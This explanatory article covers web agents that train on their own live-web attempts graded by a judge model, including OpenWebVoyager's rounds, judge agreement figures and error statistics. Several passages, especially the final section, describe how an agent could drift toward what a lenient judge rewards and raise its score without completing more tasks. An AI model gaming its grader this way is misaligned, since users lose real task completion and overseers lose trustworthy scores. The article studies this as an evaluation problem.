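# Multimodal web agents that train on their own live-web attempts, graded by another model

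## What a web agent is and why the live web gives it no score

A web agent is an AI model that operates a web browser on a user's behalf. It reads a page, chooses an action such as clicking, typing or scrolling, and repeats this with the resulting page until it has an answer or runs out of steps. A multimodal web agent uses a picture of the page as well as its text. Typical tasks are finding the cheapest hotel room in Jakarta for three nights or finding a green Xbox controller with a rating above four stars.

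Such an agent can improve through practice. It attempts tasks on live websites, meaning real public ones. Because these sites return no score, a second model, the judge, decides which attempts succeeded. Researchers train the agent on these verdicts, then have it attempt more tasks. The method needs few demonstrations, and the web offers an enormous number of places to practise. However, the agent learns whatever the judge rewards, so it trains poorly if the judge is poor.

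### A task, step by step

*OpenWebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an agent's attempt to use Google Flights to find flights from Chicago to London on 20 October, returning on 23 October. Before each action, the software that connects the model to the browser supplies a screenshot of the current page and its accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is the browser's text list of page elements, which gives each element's role (link, button, text box), its wording and a number. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) prints a five-line example from a shop page, containing a link with the name of a fax machine, the text "$279.49", and buttons for adding the machine to a cart, a wish list or a comparison.

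The agent uses the numbers to refer to items on the page. Given both views, the model writes brief reasoning and then one action. OpenWebVoyager allows seven actions: click, type, scroll, go back, wait, restart from Google Search, and answer. To fill in a destination, for instance, the agent gives the typing command, the number of the text box and the word "London". The software carries out the action in the browser and returns a screenshot and tree of the new page, and the cycle repeats. On the flight task, the last page listed fares. In its final reasoning, the agent noted prices from $706 to $834, and it answered that the average round trip was about $750.

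He and colleagues present this attempt as a success, but a stricter reader might object that the answer names none of the requested flights. Nothing on Google Flights shows which judgment is correct.

A shorter trace, from *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ends in failure. The task was to find the closest five-star dentist to the US zip code 98011. In its first step, the agent clicked the search box on a health directory, typed "dentist" and pressed Enter, since this system allows several actions per step. The site returned dentists in Quincy, Washington. Over the next two steps, the agent opened the rating filter, selected five stars and applied it. In the fourth, it answered with the name of a dentist 0.2 miles away with a rating of 5.0. The name, distance and rating all appear on the page, but the distance is measured from the centre of Quincy because the agent never entered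 the zip code. The judge rejected the attempt because the search location was still Quincy. The website had responded just as it would have to a correct search.

### The task in symbols

Papers on web agents share a formal description, the partially observable Markov decision process. The name is heavier than the idea. A task *q* consists of an instruction and a starting page. At step *t* the agent receives an observation oₜ, here the screenshot and the tree. The policy π, which is the model regarded as a rule for choosing actions, produces a passage of reasoning hₜ and an action aₜ:

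(hₜ, aₜ) ~ π( · | q, o₁, h₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the model draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one try and fail on the next. The history on the right-hand side soon grows too long for a model to process, so developers trim it. OpenWebVoyager keeps all earlier reasoning and actions but only the three latest screenshots and the current tree.

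Each action may change the website's state sₜ, which includes everything on the site's servers. Most of this is not displayed on any page, and the problem is called "partially observable" because the agent doesn't receive the full state. The attempt ends when the agent answers or reaches its step limit (30 in most of OpenWebRL's tests), or when the browser fails. The trajectory τ = (o₁, h₁, a₁, o₂, h₂, a₂, …) is the complete record of the attempt. The agent receives a single reward R at the end, which is 1 if it did the task and 0 if it did not.

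A single score for a whole attempt gives the agent little to learn from. In the dentist trace, the mistake is in the first step, but the 0 applies equally to all four steps. A person or a program also has to determine R.

### Where the score comes from

Researchers who run the website themselves can compute R with code. WebArena is the standard example. Zhou and colleagues built a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system from open-source software and filled them with data from real counterparts. They wrote 812 tasks, each with its own check. One task is to post a question about whether a visitor needs a car in New York. The checking program finds the newest post, confirms that it is in the city's forum, and looks for the words "a car in NYC". Other checks query the site's database. The agent may reach the result by any route.

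All this requires access to the source code and administrative access to the sites, as *SkillWeaver* (2025), a later paper that uses WebArena, explains. The researchers can also undo whatever an agent has done by restarting the site from its original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. This lets every attempt begin from the same state.

A language model does a small part of the grading even here. For 82 of the tasks, GPT-4 decides whether the agent's answer means the same as a stored correct answer. In 49 of those, the answer is just a date or a length of time that the agent may have written in another format. Comparing an answer with a stored one is far easier than grading without a correct answer.

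Tasks on live websites often have no correct answer that can be stored. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote 643 tasks for 15 popular sites in *WebVoyager*, the forerunner of OpenWebVoyager, and tried to record an answer for each. They considered the answer complete and stable, even in the short term, for only 22.3% of the tasks. Some of the rest were open-ended, such as requests for a summary. Others had too many valid answers to list, or depended on information like ticket prices that could change at any time.

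The sites change too. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) rechecked 650 randomly drawn tasks from *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which had been collected on real websites about two years earlier. They found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution. Fixed scoring rules, such as requiring the agent to reach a certain address, break for the same reason. Test designers can use only questions whose answers never change, which Xue and colleagues consider a reasonable compromise. This is a major limitation, though, because it excludes everything time-sensitive and every task that ends in an action instead of an answer.

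Researchers also see only a live site's pages, not the database that records, for example, whether a sofa is really in a shopping cart. In the notation above, WebArena's programs can compute R from the states sₜ. A judge on the live web has only the task and the trajectory, often just part of it, so its verdict J(q, τ) is an estimate of R that can err in either direction.

People can supply that estimate, and human evaluators provided the main results in WebVoyager, with a model as a possible substitute. But training requires too many verdicts for people to supply, so the judge has to be a model. Yang and colleagues estimate that a typical training run needs 43,200 verdicts.

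### The loop and filtered imitation

Training on live attempts then comes down to four steps.

1. Attempt: the agent tries a batch of tasks on live websites, often several times each, while software records the trajectories. A site can block the agent or fail to load, so that a sensible attempt ends in failure.
2. Judge: the judge reads each trajectory and returns 1 or 0. It can accept a plausible wrong answer, as a laxer judge might have done with the dentist, or reject a correct one.
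3. Train: researchers adjust the model so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. The adjustment strengthens everything in an accepted trajectory, including lucky guesses and skipped checks.
4. Repeat: the updated agent attempts new tasks, and another round begins. Mistakes that passed the judge in one round shape the attempts of the next, and the agent's behaviour can drift towards what the judge rewards and away from what the user asked for.

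An attempt on the live web often scores 0 because the website blocked the agent or failed to load, rather than because the agent made a mistake. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed attempts by their own agents and traced 51 to access restrictions, human-verification tests, loading failures and similar problems. They had run these attempts without the paid browser service they otherwise used to get past such obstacles, so the share would probably be lower with it.

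The simplest version of the training step is filtered imitation, which some papers call rejection sampling or filtered behaviour cloning. Researchers discard every trajectory that the judge rejected and fine-tune the agent, that is, continue its training, on the remainder. In symbols, they adjust π to maximise

Σ J(q, τ) · Σₜ log π(hₜ, aₜ | q, o₁, h₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

where the outer sum runs over all recorded trajectories and the inner sum over the steps of each. Where J is 0 the trajectory drops out. Where J is 1, the agent becomes more likely to produce the same reasoning and the same action in the same situation. Failures teach nothing under this scheme. The reinforcement-learning systems of 2026 use them as well, by comparing several attempts at one task.

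In filtered imitation, accepting a bad trajectory does much more harm than rejecting a good one, because the agent practises the mistake, whereas a wrong rejection only loses an example. The same judge produces worse training data for a weaker agent, even though weak agents have the most to gain from practice. Suppose the judge accepts every success and 10% of failures (a false positive rate of 10%). If an agent succeeds in 10 attempts out of 100, the training set holds 19 trajectories, 9 of them wrong. The judge's precision, the share of accepted trajectories that really succeeded, is then 53%. If the agent succeeds in 50 attempts out of 100, the judge accepts 55 trajectories, 5 of them wrong, and its precision is 91%.

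### Demonstrations and own attempts

An agent can also learn by imitating trajectories it didn't produce. In OpenWebVoyager, OpenAI's GPT-4o first carried out tasks on live websites, and a much smaller open model learned to reproduce GPT-4o's reasoning and actions. The small model then started to learn from its own attempts. The training formula is nearly the same in both phases, but the trajectories come from a different model, which changes what the agent can learn.

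Demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a student things it cannot yet do at all. However, the stronger model must generate every step of a demonstration, whereas it can judge a finished trajectory in a single call. Demonstrations also mostly show the pages that a competent agent reaches, so they rarely cover where a student ends up after opening the wrong menu. The student's own attempts do cover those pages, but filtered imitation can only strengthen what the student already manages some of the time. For example, if it never sets the dates on a flight search, no accepted trajectory will show it how.

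These agents therefore usually get a warm start, a limited phase of training on demonstrations before they learn from their own attempts. OpenWebVoyager used 1,165 demonstrations and OpenWebRL used 412. By comparison, MolmoWeb, an open web agent trained entirely by imitation, used 278,000 curated trajectories, according to Yang and colleagues.

### The test sets

Research in this area repeatedly uses five collections of tasks. Three of them use live websites, where a model usually grades both the training attempts and the final test, so a lenient judge can count failed attempts as successes in both.

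- WebVoyager is the name of a test set as well as of the agent in the same paper. It has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, among them Amazon, Booking and Google Flights, and some later work uses a version of 595 tasks without the infeasible ones. It is fairly easy: Xue and colleagues found that an agent that merely ran a Google search and opened a result could solve 51 of 100 sampled tasks.
- Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 real sites, with human demonstrations and saved copies of the pages. Deng and colleagues split the test tasks into three groups, which cover new tasks on familiar sites, unseen sites, and whole subject areas absent from training.
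- Online-Mind2Web, from Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, many of them taken or adapted from Mind2Web. The same search-only agent solved 22% of a sample.
- DeepShop covers shopping alone. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepShop*, assembled 150 queries in five product categories that combine product attributes, search filters and a sorting order, for use on live sites.
- WebArena has 812 tasks on recreated websites, with the coded checks that live sites do not allow.

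## Early 2024: models begin to grade web tasks

WebVoyager (He et al., January 2024) tested whether GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, could replace human graders. The goal was cheaper evaluation, and the work involved no training, but other researchers soon used similar judges to choose training data.

### WebVoyager's judge

The judge received the task, the agent's final answer and screenshots from the attempt, but not the list of actions. The prompt required an explanation followed by a verdict of success or failure, and a two-part task counted as failed if either part was missing.

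The prompt also required the judge to trust the screenshots when the answer contradicted them, but to believe the answer about anything they didn't show. The second rule is partly justified because the agent could read PDF files that never appeared on screen, but it also lets an invented price pass as long as no screenshot contradicts it.

To test GPT-4V as a judge, He et al. had three people grade each of 300 attempts using all the screenshots and actions, then combined their verdicts into one label per attempt. GPT-4V's grades matched these labels on 85.3% of attempts, or all but about 44.

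A figure like 85.3% is hard to interpret alone, because two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Two people who each accept 90% of attempts at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their usual acceptance rates but decided independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4V accepted 58.3% of attempts, and people had accepted 59.1% across the full set of tasks, so pₑ is 0.583 × 0.591 + 0.417 × 0.409, or about 0.515. Kappa is then (0.853 − 0.515) / 0.485, or about 0.70, which is the value He and colleagues report.

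They considered this on par with people, whose agreement with each other also had a kappa of 0.7. The comparison probably favors the judge, because the human figure was measured before the graders discussed their disagreements, while the judge's figure uses the cleaner labels from after the discussion.

The false positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts, matters most for training. GPT-4V and the human graders accepted almost the same share of attempts, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections should be about equally common, at 22 each. With about 123 failures among the 300 attempts, that gives a rough estimate of 18%. Later checks were much less favourable. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) put this judge's false positive rate at 45% or more, and no model judge in *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had a precision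 above 70%.

Two other results from WebVoyager bear on training. When the judge saw only the last screenshot instead of the full set, agreement fell to 75.3% and kappa to 0.51. Judges also favoured agents built on their own model. When GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus each graded agents built on all three models, each ranked its own agent first. Claude 3 Opus gave its agent a success rate of 61.6%, while the other two judges gave that agent 52.8% and 55.4% and ranked it last.

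### From verdicts to better agents

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) used a judge's verdicts to improve agents. Pan and colleagues built two kinds of judge. One was GPT-4V, prompted much as in WebVoyager. The other used two models. The first described each screenshot, and the second gave a verdict based on the description, the task and the list of actions. Pan and colleagues trained the describing model on 1,263 screenshots, with descriptions that GPT-4V had drafted and people had corrected. They did not give this model the task, because a model given the task tended to describe helpful details that were not on the page.

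In most experiments, these judges received only the last screenshot, and adding earlier ones did not help. This seems to conflict with WebVoyager's results, but Pan and colleagues' judges also received the list of actions, which may have made up for the missing screenshots.

On WebArena, GPT-4V's verdicts matched the coded checks 80.6% of the time. The two-model judge reached 82.1% with GPT-4 as the second model and 74.4% with Mixtral, an open model. Accuracy doesn't show how well a judge identifies successes here, because the agent under evaluation succeeded on only about 15% of tasks. A judge that rejected every attempt would have scored higher, at about 85%, but it would have identified no successes and its kappa would have been 0.

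The better evidence for the judge's verdicts is that they helped the agent complete more tasks. Pan and colleagues first used them for retries. When the judge rejected an attempt, the agent wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and tried again, up to three times. With GPT-4V as the judge, this raised the agent's success rate on WebArena from 15.6% to about 20%, a relative gain of 29%. The method involved no training, and the agent kept nothing from one task to the next.

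They then tried filtered imitation on phones instead of websites. An agent called CogAgent made 737 attempts at 80 iPhone tasks. The judge graded individual steps, and the researchers trained the agent only on steps that made progress. On 52 new tasks, its successes rose from 8 to 14. Training on all the attempts without filtering raised them to 11, so filtering accounted for about half of the gain. In a larger Android experiment with 96 test tasks, another agent's successes rose from 15 to 18.9 without the filter and to 26 with it, averaged over three training runs.

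When a judge decides whether an agent should retry a task, wrongly rejecting a success is worse than wrongly accepting a failure. A wrong rejection makes the agent redo a task it has already completed, and the second try nearly always fails, while a wrong acceptance only leaves a failure in place. In filtered imitation, wrong acceptances are worse, so a judge that works well for retries may be too lenient for training.

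Pan and colleagues also checked human demonstrations, the obvious alternative, from a well-known Android collection. About 36% of those they checked had failed, often because the person stopped early or did the wrong task, so data from people needs filtering too.

### The first self-trained web agents

The first web agents to train on their own attempts worked mostly on recreated or simulated sites, where code could check whether training had helped. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) had the open model Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat attempt all 812 WebArena tasks. They discarded attempts in which the agent called the task impossible, gave no real answer or ran into an error, and used no separate judge. Of the 58 attempts that remained, 43% had succeeded according to WebArena's checks, compared with 7% of all attempts. Those checks played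 no part in the selection.

Training on this small and mostly wrong set still raised the success rate from 7.14% to 8.87%. Adding practice examples that the model had invented, including the web pages, raised it to 9.36%, 18 more tasks than before training. Both gains are small, and even an agent that always answers "not applicable" without opening a page scores 4.68%. Patel and colleagues tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

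A second round did not help. The filter now kept 131 attempts, but only 25% had succeeded, and the agent trained on them scored 8.37%. Some of the 131 were older attempts that the researchers reused when a new one failed the filter. A more basic cause is probably that the filter mainly caught attempts in which the agent gave up. The first round's training data contained none of those, so the agent may have learned to give up less often and finish with a wrong answer instead, which the filter could not detect.

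Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, went beyond filtered imitation by learning from failures as well. Their training method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of actions from the same situation x, a better one a⁺ and a worse one a⁻. It adjusts the agent π to minimise

−log σ( β log [π(a⁺|x) / π₀(a⁺|x)] − β log [π(a⁻|x) / π₀(a⁻|x)] )

where π₀ is the agent before this training and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity falls as a⁺ becomes more likely and a⁻ less likely than they were under π₀. A larger β keeps the new agent closer to the old one.

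The pairs came from a tree search. On each page, the agent proposed several actions, and the same underlying model ranked them by how useful they seemed. The search followed actions that looked promising or that it had rarely tried. When it reached the end of the task, it passed the final score of 1 or 0 back to every action along the way. Each action's value combined its average result with the model's ranking. Two actions on the same page formed a pair if their values differed enough.

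This gives the agent much more information than one score per attempt. In the dentist task, for example, branches that entered the zip code would succeed more often than branches that skipped it, so the search could trace the failure to the first step.

On WebShop, a simulated shop scored by code, filtered imitation raised the success rate from 28.6% to only 31.3%. Preference training on whole attempts reached 37.5% or 40.6% (the paper gives both figures), and step-by-step pairs added 0.9 points. When the trained agent could also search during the test, it reached 50.5%, about the same as the average person's rate.

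Putta and colleagues then trained an agent on a live website, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. GPT-4V judged each attempt from the final screenshot and the list of actions. It checked the date and time, the party size, the user's details, and whether the agent had clicked the button that completes the reservation. Most of the gain from training came from the simplest step, one round of filtered imitation on 600 accepted attempts, which raised the success rate of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 18.6% to 67.2%. The full training method reached 81.7%, and adding search during the test raised that to 95.4%.

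This was model-graded training on the live web, but it covered only one site and one kind of task, for which the researchers could write a checklist. The site offered no independent score, so the reported gains presumably depend on the judge too. Searching a live site is risky because the agent has to try actions that may be mistakes and can't always undo them. Putta and colleagues warn against using the method freely where an error could send an email or a payment.

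The largest gains on recreated sites came in November 2024 with *WebRL* (Qi, Liu et al., 2024), which trained a dedicated judge instead of prompting a general model. Given the task, the agent's past actions and the final page, the judge output a yes or no on whether the agent had succeeded. *WebRL* also built its own curriculum by generating new tasks from those the agent had failed and filtering them with a second model that estimated the agent's chance of success.

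To limit drift and forgetting, WebRL mixed earlier successes into later training and penalised updates that moved the agent too far from its previous version. It measured that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. On WebArena-Lite, a reduced version of WebArena, the success rate of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. GPT-4 Turbo, without such training, scored 17.6%. Coded checks produced these scores, so a lenient judge can't explain the improvement. But Qi and colleagues changed the judge, the tasks and the training method together, so the result doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

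### Judging compared with doing

These results encouraged the belief that judging an attempt is much easier than making a successful one. If so, a model can usefully grade an agent as capable as itself, and agents can improve without a stronger model to learn from.

The best argument for using a model to grade attempts is that an agent's errors accumulate over many steps. An OpenTable booking took 13.9 steps on average. An agent that gets each of 14 steps right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete only 49% of its attempts. The judge, by contrast, makes a single choice between two options and can see the finished record. Many web tasks are also hard to complete but easy to check. Finding a green controller with a rating above four stars may take a long search, but one product page can confirm the result.

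The argument is much weaker for a task like finding the cheapest controller, because the evidence includes every other controller in the shop. He and colleagues describe agents that named a cheap product visible on the page without sorting the list by price. The product and price are real, so the answer looks right. To reject it, a judge has to notice that the agent never sorted the list, which is difficult without a record of its actions. To find the correct answer, the judge would have to search the shop, which is the original task. He and colleagues attributed 21.8% of WebVoyager's failures to mistakes of this kind, in which an answer or action seemed correct but was not.

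A judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent. On Google Flights, the GPT-4o agent failed to select "one way" for one-way trips because it treated entering only a departure date as enough. A judge built on the same model could easily make the same error and accept the attempt.

Pan and colleagues examined wrong verdicts from their GPT-4V and GPT-4 judges and traced about half to faulty reasoning, another 30% to ambiguity in the task or in what counted as success, and only 5–10% to misread or badly described screenshots. Better models may make fewer reasoning errors, but they still can't determine requirements that the user never stated.

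## October 2024: OpenWebVoyager trains on its own live-web attempts

OpenWebVoyager extended this kind of training from one live website, the restaurant-booking service in Agent Q, to 48. It started with Idefics2, an open 8-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. The model first trained on GPT-4o's demonstrations, then went through three rounds of attempting new tasks and training on the attempts that GPT-4o accepted.

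### The warm start

The 48 sites were the 15 in the WebVoyager test set and 37 from Mind2Web, with four in both. He and colleagues gathered 1,516 tasks from four sources:

- 516 came from Mind2Web's training data, with new dates for the travel tasks.
- 460 were general requests from users, which began at a search engine.
- 300 came from a language model that read example tasks and wrote similar ones, 20 for each WebVoyager site.
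- 240 were easy tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, five per site. A person could complete each in two to six steps.

GPT-4o made up to two attempts at each task. The researchers discarded attempts that ran out of steps and kept 1,165 that ended in an answer, totaling 7,253 steps. The paper's introduction describes the kept attempts as successful, but according to its method section, some ended in wrong answers. The paper doesn't report how many, but wrong answers were probably a small minority, because it reports that GPT-4o finished tasks only slightly more often than it succeeded.

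The warm start therefore used imitation learning on demonstrations that had not been filtered for success. These demonstrations also stayed in the training data for all three later rounds, so the agent kept training on GPT-4o's mistakes.

### What the agent sees

GPT-4o worked with the screenshots and accessibility trees of the three latest pages. Idefics2 could take in less, because the researchers trained it on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, the fragments of text or image that a model processes. Idefics2 turns each screenshot into just 64 tokens, but an accessibility tree is usually far longer, so the agent kept three screenshots and only one tree. The researchers also removed the long instructions that GPT-4o had received, since the agent had learned the answer format from the demonstrations.

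The original WebVoyager agent received screenshots with numbered boxes drawn on them. Open models had trouble reading the numbers, so OpenWebVoyager gave Idefics2, a small model, plain screenshots and supplied the numbers in the accessibility tree instead.

As a result, the agent relied mainly on text, which He and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It could see roughly how the last three pages looked but could read only the current one in detail. To compare prices across pages, it usually needed to have written the earlier price in its reasoning.

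### The training objective

Let cₜ be the shortened history that the agent sees at step *t*. In every phase, He and colleagues adjusted the agent π to maximise the average, over all trajectories in a training set D, of

Σₜ [ log π(hₜ | q, cₜ) + log π(aₜ | q, cₜ, hₜ) ]

The first term is the log-probability of the recorded reasoning hₜ, and the second is the log-probability of the recorded action aₜ given that reasoning. Their sum is the log-probability of both, so this is the filtered-imitation formula, except that the judge's verdict determines what goes into D instead of appearing in the formula.

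Only D changes between phases. In the warm start, D is the set of demonstrations, D₀. In round *j*, it is D₀ ∪ Dⱼ, where Dⱼ contains the attempts that GPT-4o accepted in that round. Each round starts from the previous round's agent and makes 300 updates of 64 examples each, or two to three passes through the data.

Each training round leaves out accepted attempts from earlier rounds. OpenWebVoyager tested keeping them in the second round. The resulting agent completed 25 of 120 test tasks (20.8%), compared with 28 (23.3%) without them. This difference is too small to show which choice is better.

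### Three rounds of practice

For each round, a model wrote 480 new tasks, ten per site, that resembled earlier tasks without duplicating them. The agent tried each task up to five times, stopping once GPT-4o accepted an attempt. He and colleagues set the agent's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to 1.2, a high setting that made the attempts more likely to differ.

| Round | Tasks accepted on first attempt | Tasks accepted within five attempts | Steps in accepted attempts | Total attempts (estimate) |
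|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 152 (31.7%) | 943 | 2,010 |
| 2 | 16.0% | 205 (42.7%) | 1,324 | 1,890 |
| 3 | 18.8% | 207 (43.1%) | 1,333 | 1,810 |

The last column is calculated from the published success rates after one to five attempts, which show how many tasks needed another try. Each attempt took about three minutes, so the first round took around 100 hours of browsing. It produced 152 training examples.

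GPT-4o accepted about 8% of attempts in the first round. Its false positive rate on these attempts therefore can't have been much above 8%, which is lower than the rough estimate of 18% for GPT-4V in WebVoyager. But with so few successes, even a low false positive rate means that a large share of the accepted attempts are failures. If GPT-4o accepted 4% of the failures, about 77 of the 152 accepted attempts were failures, and its precision was about 50%.

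Repeated attempts add to the problem. When the agent cannot do a task, the judge has five chances to pass a failed attempt by mistake, and a single mistake puts that attempt into the training set. At a false positive rate of 4%, this would happen for 18% of such tasks if the judge's errors were independent.

Because so few attempts were accepted, it is also unclear whether practice used fewer GPT-4o calls per training example than the warm start, though it used fewer in total. Each verdict takes one call, so if GPT-4o judged every attempt, it made about 13 calls per accepted attempt in the first round and about 9 in the later rounds. The warm-start demonstrations averaged about 6 calls each, plus the calls spent on discarded attempts.

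### What the agent gained

He and colleagues tested the agent after each phase on three sets of tasks, with GPT-4o again deciding which attempts succeeded. All the WebVoyager sites had appeared in training, as had the 33 sites in one of the Mind2Web sets. The other Mind2Web set used six unseen sites. The paper gives mostly percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Agent | WebVoyager (643 tasks) | Mind2Web, seen sites (112) | Mind2Web, unseen sites (106) |
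|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 128 (19.9%) | 7 (6.3%) | 7 (6.6%) |
| Round 1 | 145 (22.6%) | 8 (7.1%) | 8 (7.5%) |
| Round 2 | 146 (22.7%) | 16 (14.3%) | 11 (10.4%) |
| Round 3 | 166 (25.8%) | 22 (19.6%) | 11 (10.4%) |
| Round 3 with extra attempts by the agent | 164 (25.5%) | 18 (16.1%) | 19 (17.9%) |
| Round 3 with extra attempts by GPT-4o | 176 (27.4%) | 23 (20.5%) | 17 (16.0%) |

Over three rounds, the agent gained 38 tasks on WebVoyager, 15 on the seen Mind2Web sites and 4 on the unseen ones. Some of this could be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for checking. A success rate *p* on *n* tasks has a standard error of

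SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the difference between two success rates has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference. For OpenWebVoyager this gives:

- WebVoyager: a gain of 5.9 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 10.5.
- Mind2Web, seen sites: a gain of 13.4 points, with an interval from 4.8 to 22.0.
- Mind2Web, unseen sites: a gain of 3.8 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 11.3.

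The gains on seen sites are therefore probably not due to chance alone, but their size is very uncertain. The gain on unseen sites could easily be zero.

Miller recommends comparing two agents task by task when they attempt the same tasks, which usually narrows the interval. The published totals don't allow this comparison, but it could hardly show that training helped on unseen sites. In the most favourable case, the agent kept all seven of its earlier successes and added four. If training had made no difference, four changed outcomes would still all go in the same direction one time in eight.

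The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat tasks as independent, although tasks on the same site share menus and obstacles. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. This problem matters most for the unseen set, which has only six sites.

The results for single rounds are even less certain. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. OpenWebVoyager's WebVoyager score rose by 2.6, 0.2 and 3.1 points in its three rounds, and these gains are too small to show which rounds helped or whether progress was slowing. Scores on live websites probably vary more than scores on coding tasks, because the sites change between tests.

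Scores on individual sites swung widely. On the site of the AI company Hugging Face, the agent completed 9 of 43 tasks after the warm start, then 11, 5 and 13. On Apple's site it completed 9, 5, 12 and 9.

### Extra attempts on difficult sites

The agent rarely succeeded on some sites even with five attempts, so those sites contributed little training data. In the third round, OpenWebVoyager tried to correct this with "difficulty-guided sampling", which added more attempts from difficult sites. A site counted as difficult if fewer than 40% of its practice tasks had produced an accepted attempt. One version of the agent trained on extra attempts of its own, and another on extra attempts by GPT-4o.

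Training on more of the agent's own attempts didn't help on seen sites. It completed 164 WebVoyager tasks instead of 166, and 18 Mind2Web tasks instead of 22. With GPT-4o's attempts, it completed 176 and 23. OpenWebVoyager suggests that the agent had succeeded only on a few simple tasks at the difficult sites, so more attempts gave it more examples of what it could already do. This is the expected limitation of filtered imitation. GPT-4o's attempts were more varied, but the difference of 12 tasks between the two on WebVoyager, out of 643, is well within sampling error.

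The results on the unseen sites don't fit this explanation. The agent completed 19 tasks there with its own extra attempts, 17 with GPT-4o's, and 11 after the ordinary third round. The rise from 11 to 19 came entirely from two of the six sites, the travel sites Tripadvisor and recreation.gov, where successes went from 3 to 11 out of 43. This may be a real improvement on travel sites, but it is also the best result among several variants, so it needs to be repeated before it counts as evidence that practice carries over to new sites.

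### Self-improvement or learning from GPT-4o

GPT-4o demonstrated the tasks, chose the training attempts and graded the tests. This makes it hard to tell how much the agent improved through its own practice and how much it learned from GPT-4o.

The first argument for calling this self-improvement is that GPT-4o contributed little after the warm start. Apart from the experiment on difficult sites, it provided no new demonstrations, only a yes or no for each attempt. The agent found every new sequence of actions itself, on pages it had reached itself. The OpenWebVoyager paper draws the same distinction between the warm start and the later rounds.

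The agent also seemed to improve on the practice tasks. GPT-4o accepted its first attempt on about 50 of 480 tasks in the first round and about 90 in the third, a gain of roughly 4 to 13 percentage points after allowing for sampling error. The share accepted within five attempts also rose, which suggests that the agent could do a wider range of tasks, not just the same ones more reliably. Each round used different tasks, though, so the later ones may have been easier.

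However, much of the later training was still imitation of GPT-4o, and the agent might have improved just from repeating those demonstrations. The agent's own attempts supplied only about 12% of the steps in the training data in the first round and just over 15% in the second and third, and the demonstrations supplied the rest. The agent had gone through each demonstration between two and three times by the end of the warm start, and more than nine times by the end of the third round.

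The researchers could have tested this by training a second copy of the warm-start agent for another 900 updates on the demonstrations alone. If that copy had also reached 25.8% on WebVoyager, the agent's own attempts would have added nothing. They report no such run. They also didn't train an agent on its unfiltered attempts, which would have shown how much GPT-4o's verdicts contributed. In an appendix to the July 2025 version, they describe the repeated rounds as a "more efficient method for distilling GPT-4o", where distilling means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's abilities.

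That appendix also describes an experiment with another open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After a warm start, the researchers trained it for one round on Idefics2's attempts, and its score on five WebVoyager sites rose from 25.7% to 31.7%. With only 218 tasks, a gain this small could be chance. The researchers take it as evidence that the method works for different models, but Qwen2.5-VL made no practice attempts of its own. If the gain is real, an agent can benefit from this data without having produced it, and practising on its own mistakes may not be what matters.

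A better starting model helped about as much as training on the agent's own attempts. On the same five sites, Idefics2 completed 48 tasks after its warm start and 65 after three rounds of this training. LLaVA-OneVision, another open model, completed 66 after a warm start alone.

### One model as teacher, judge and examiner

Training favoured attempts that GPT-4o accepted, and the test score was the share of attempts it accepted. An agent could therefore have raised its score by getting GPT-4o to accept more attempts, even if it completed no more tasks.

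OpenWebVoyager justifies its choice of judge by citing a kappa of 0.72 between GPT-4o's verdicts and human verdicts, slightly better than GPT-4V's 0.70. That agreement was measured on the original WebVoyager agents, which succeeded on more than half of their tasks. OpenWebVoyager's agents succeeded on about a fifth, so the judge had many more failures that it could mistakenly accept. The paper reports no human grading of the trained agents.

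GPT-4o was also a lenient judge. In He and colleagues' original WebVoyager experiments, it scored the GPT-4V agent's success rate at 63.0%, while GPT-4V scored it at 57.1%. For the agent built on GPT-4o, GPT-4o's score was 64.1%, compared with 55.5% from GPT-4V and 54.9% from Claude 3 Opus.

It might also favour a model that had learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with chat answers. They fine-tuned copies of two small open models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the three larger models compare the students in pairs. When GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, each gave its own student a win rate about 24–28% higher, in relative terms, than the average of the two judges' figures for that student. The bias was strongest for the smallest students. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students'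 answers. But rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting reduced the bias, so the judges were probably responding to familiar style.

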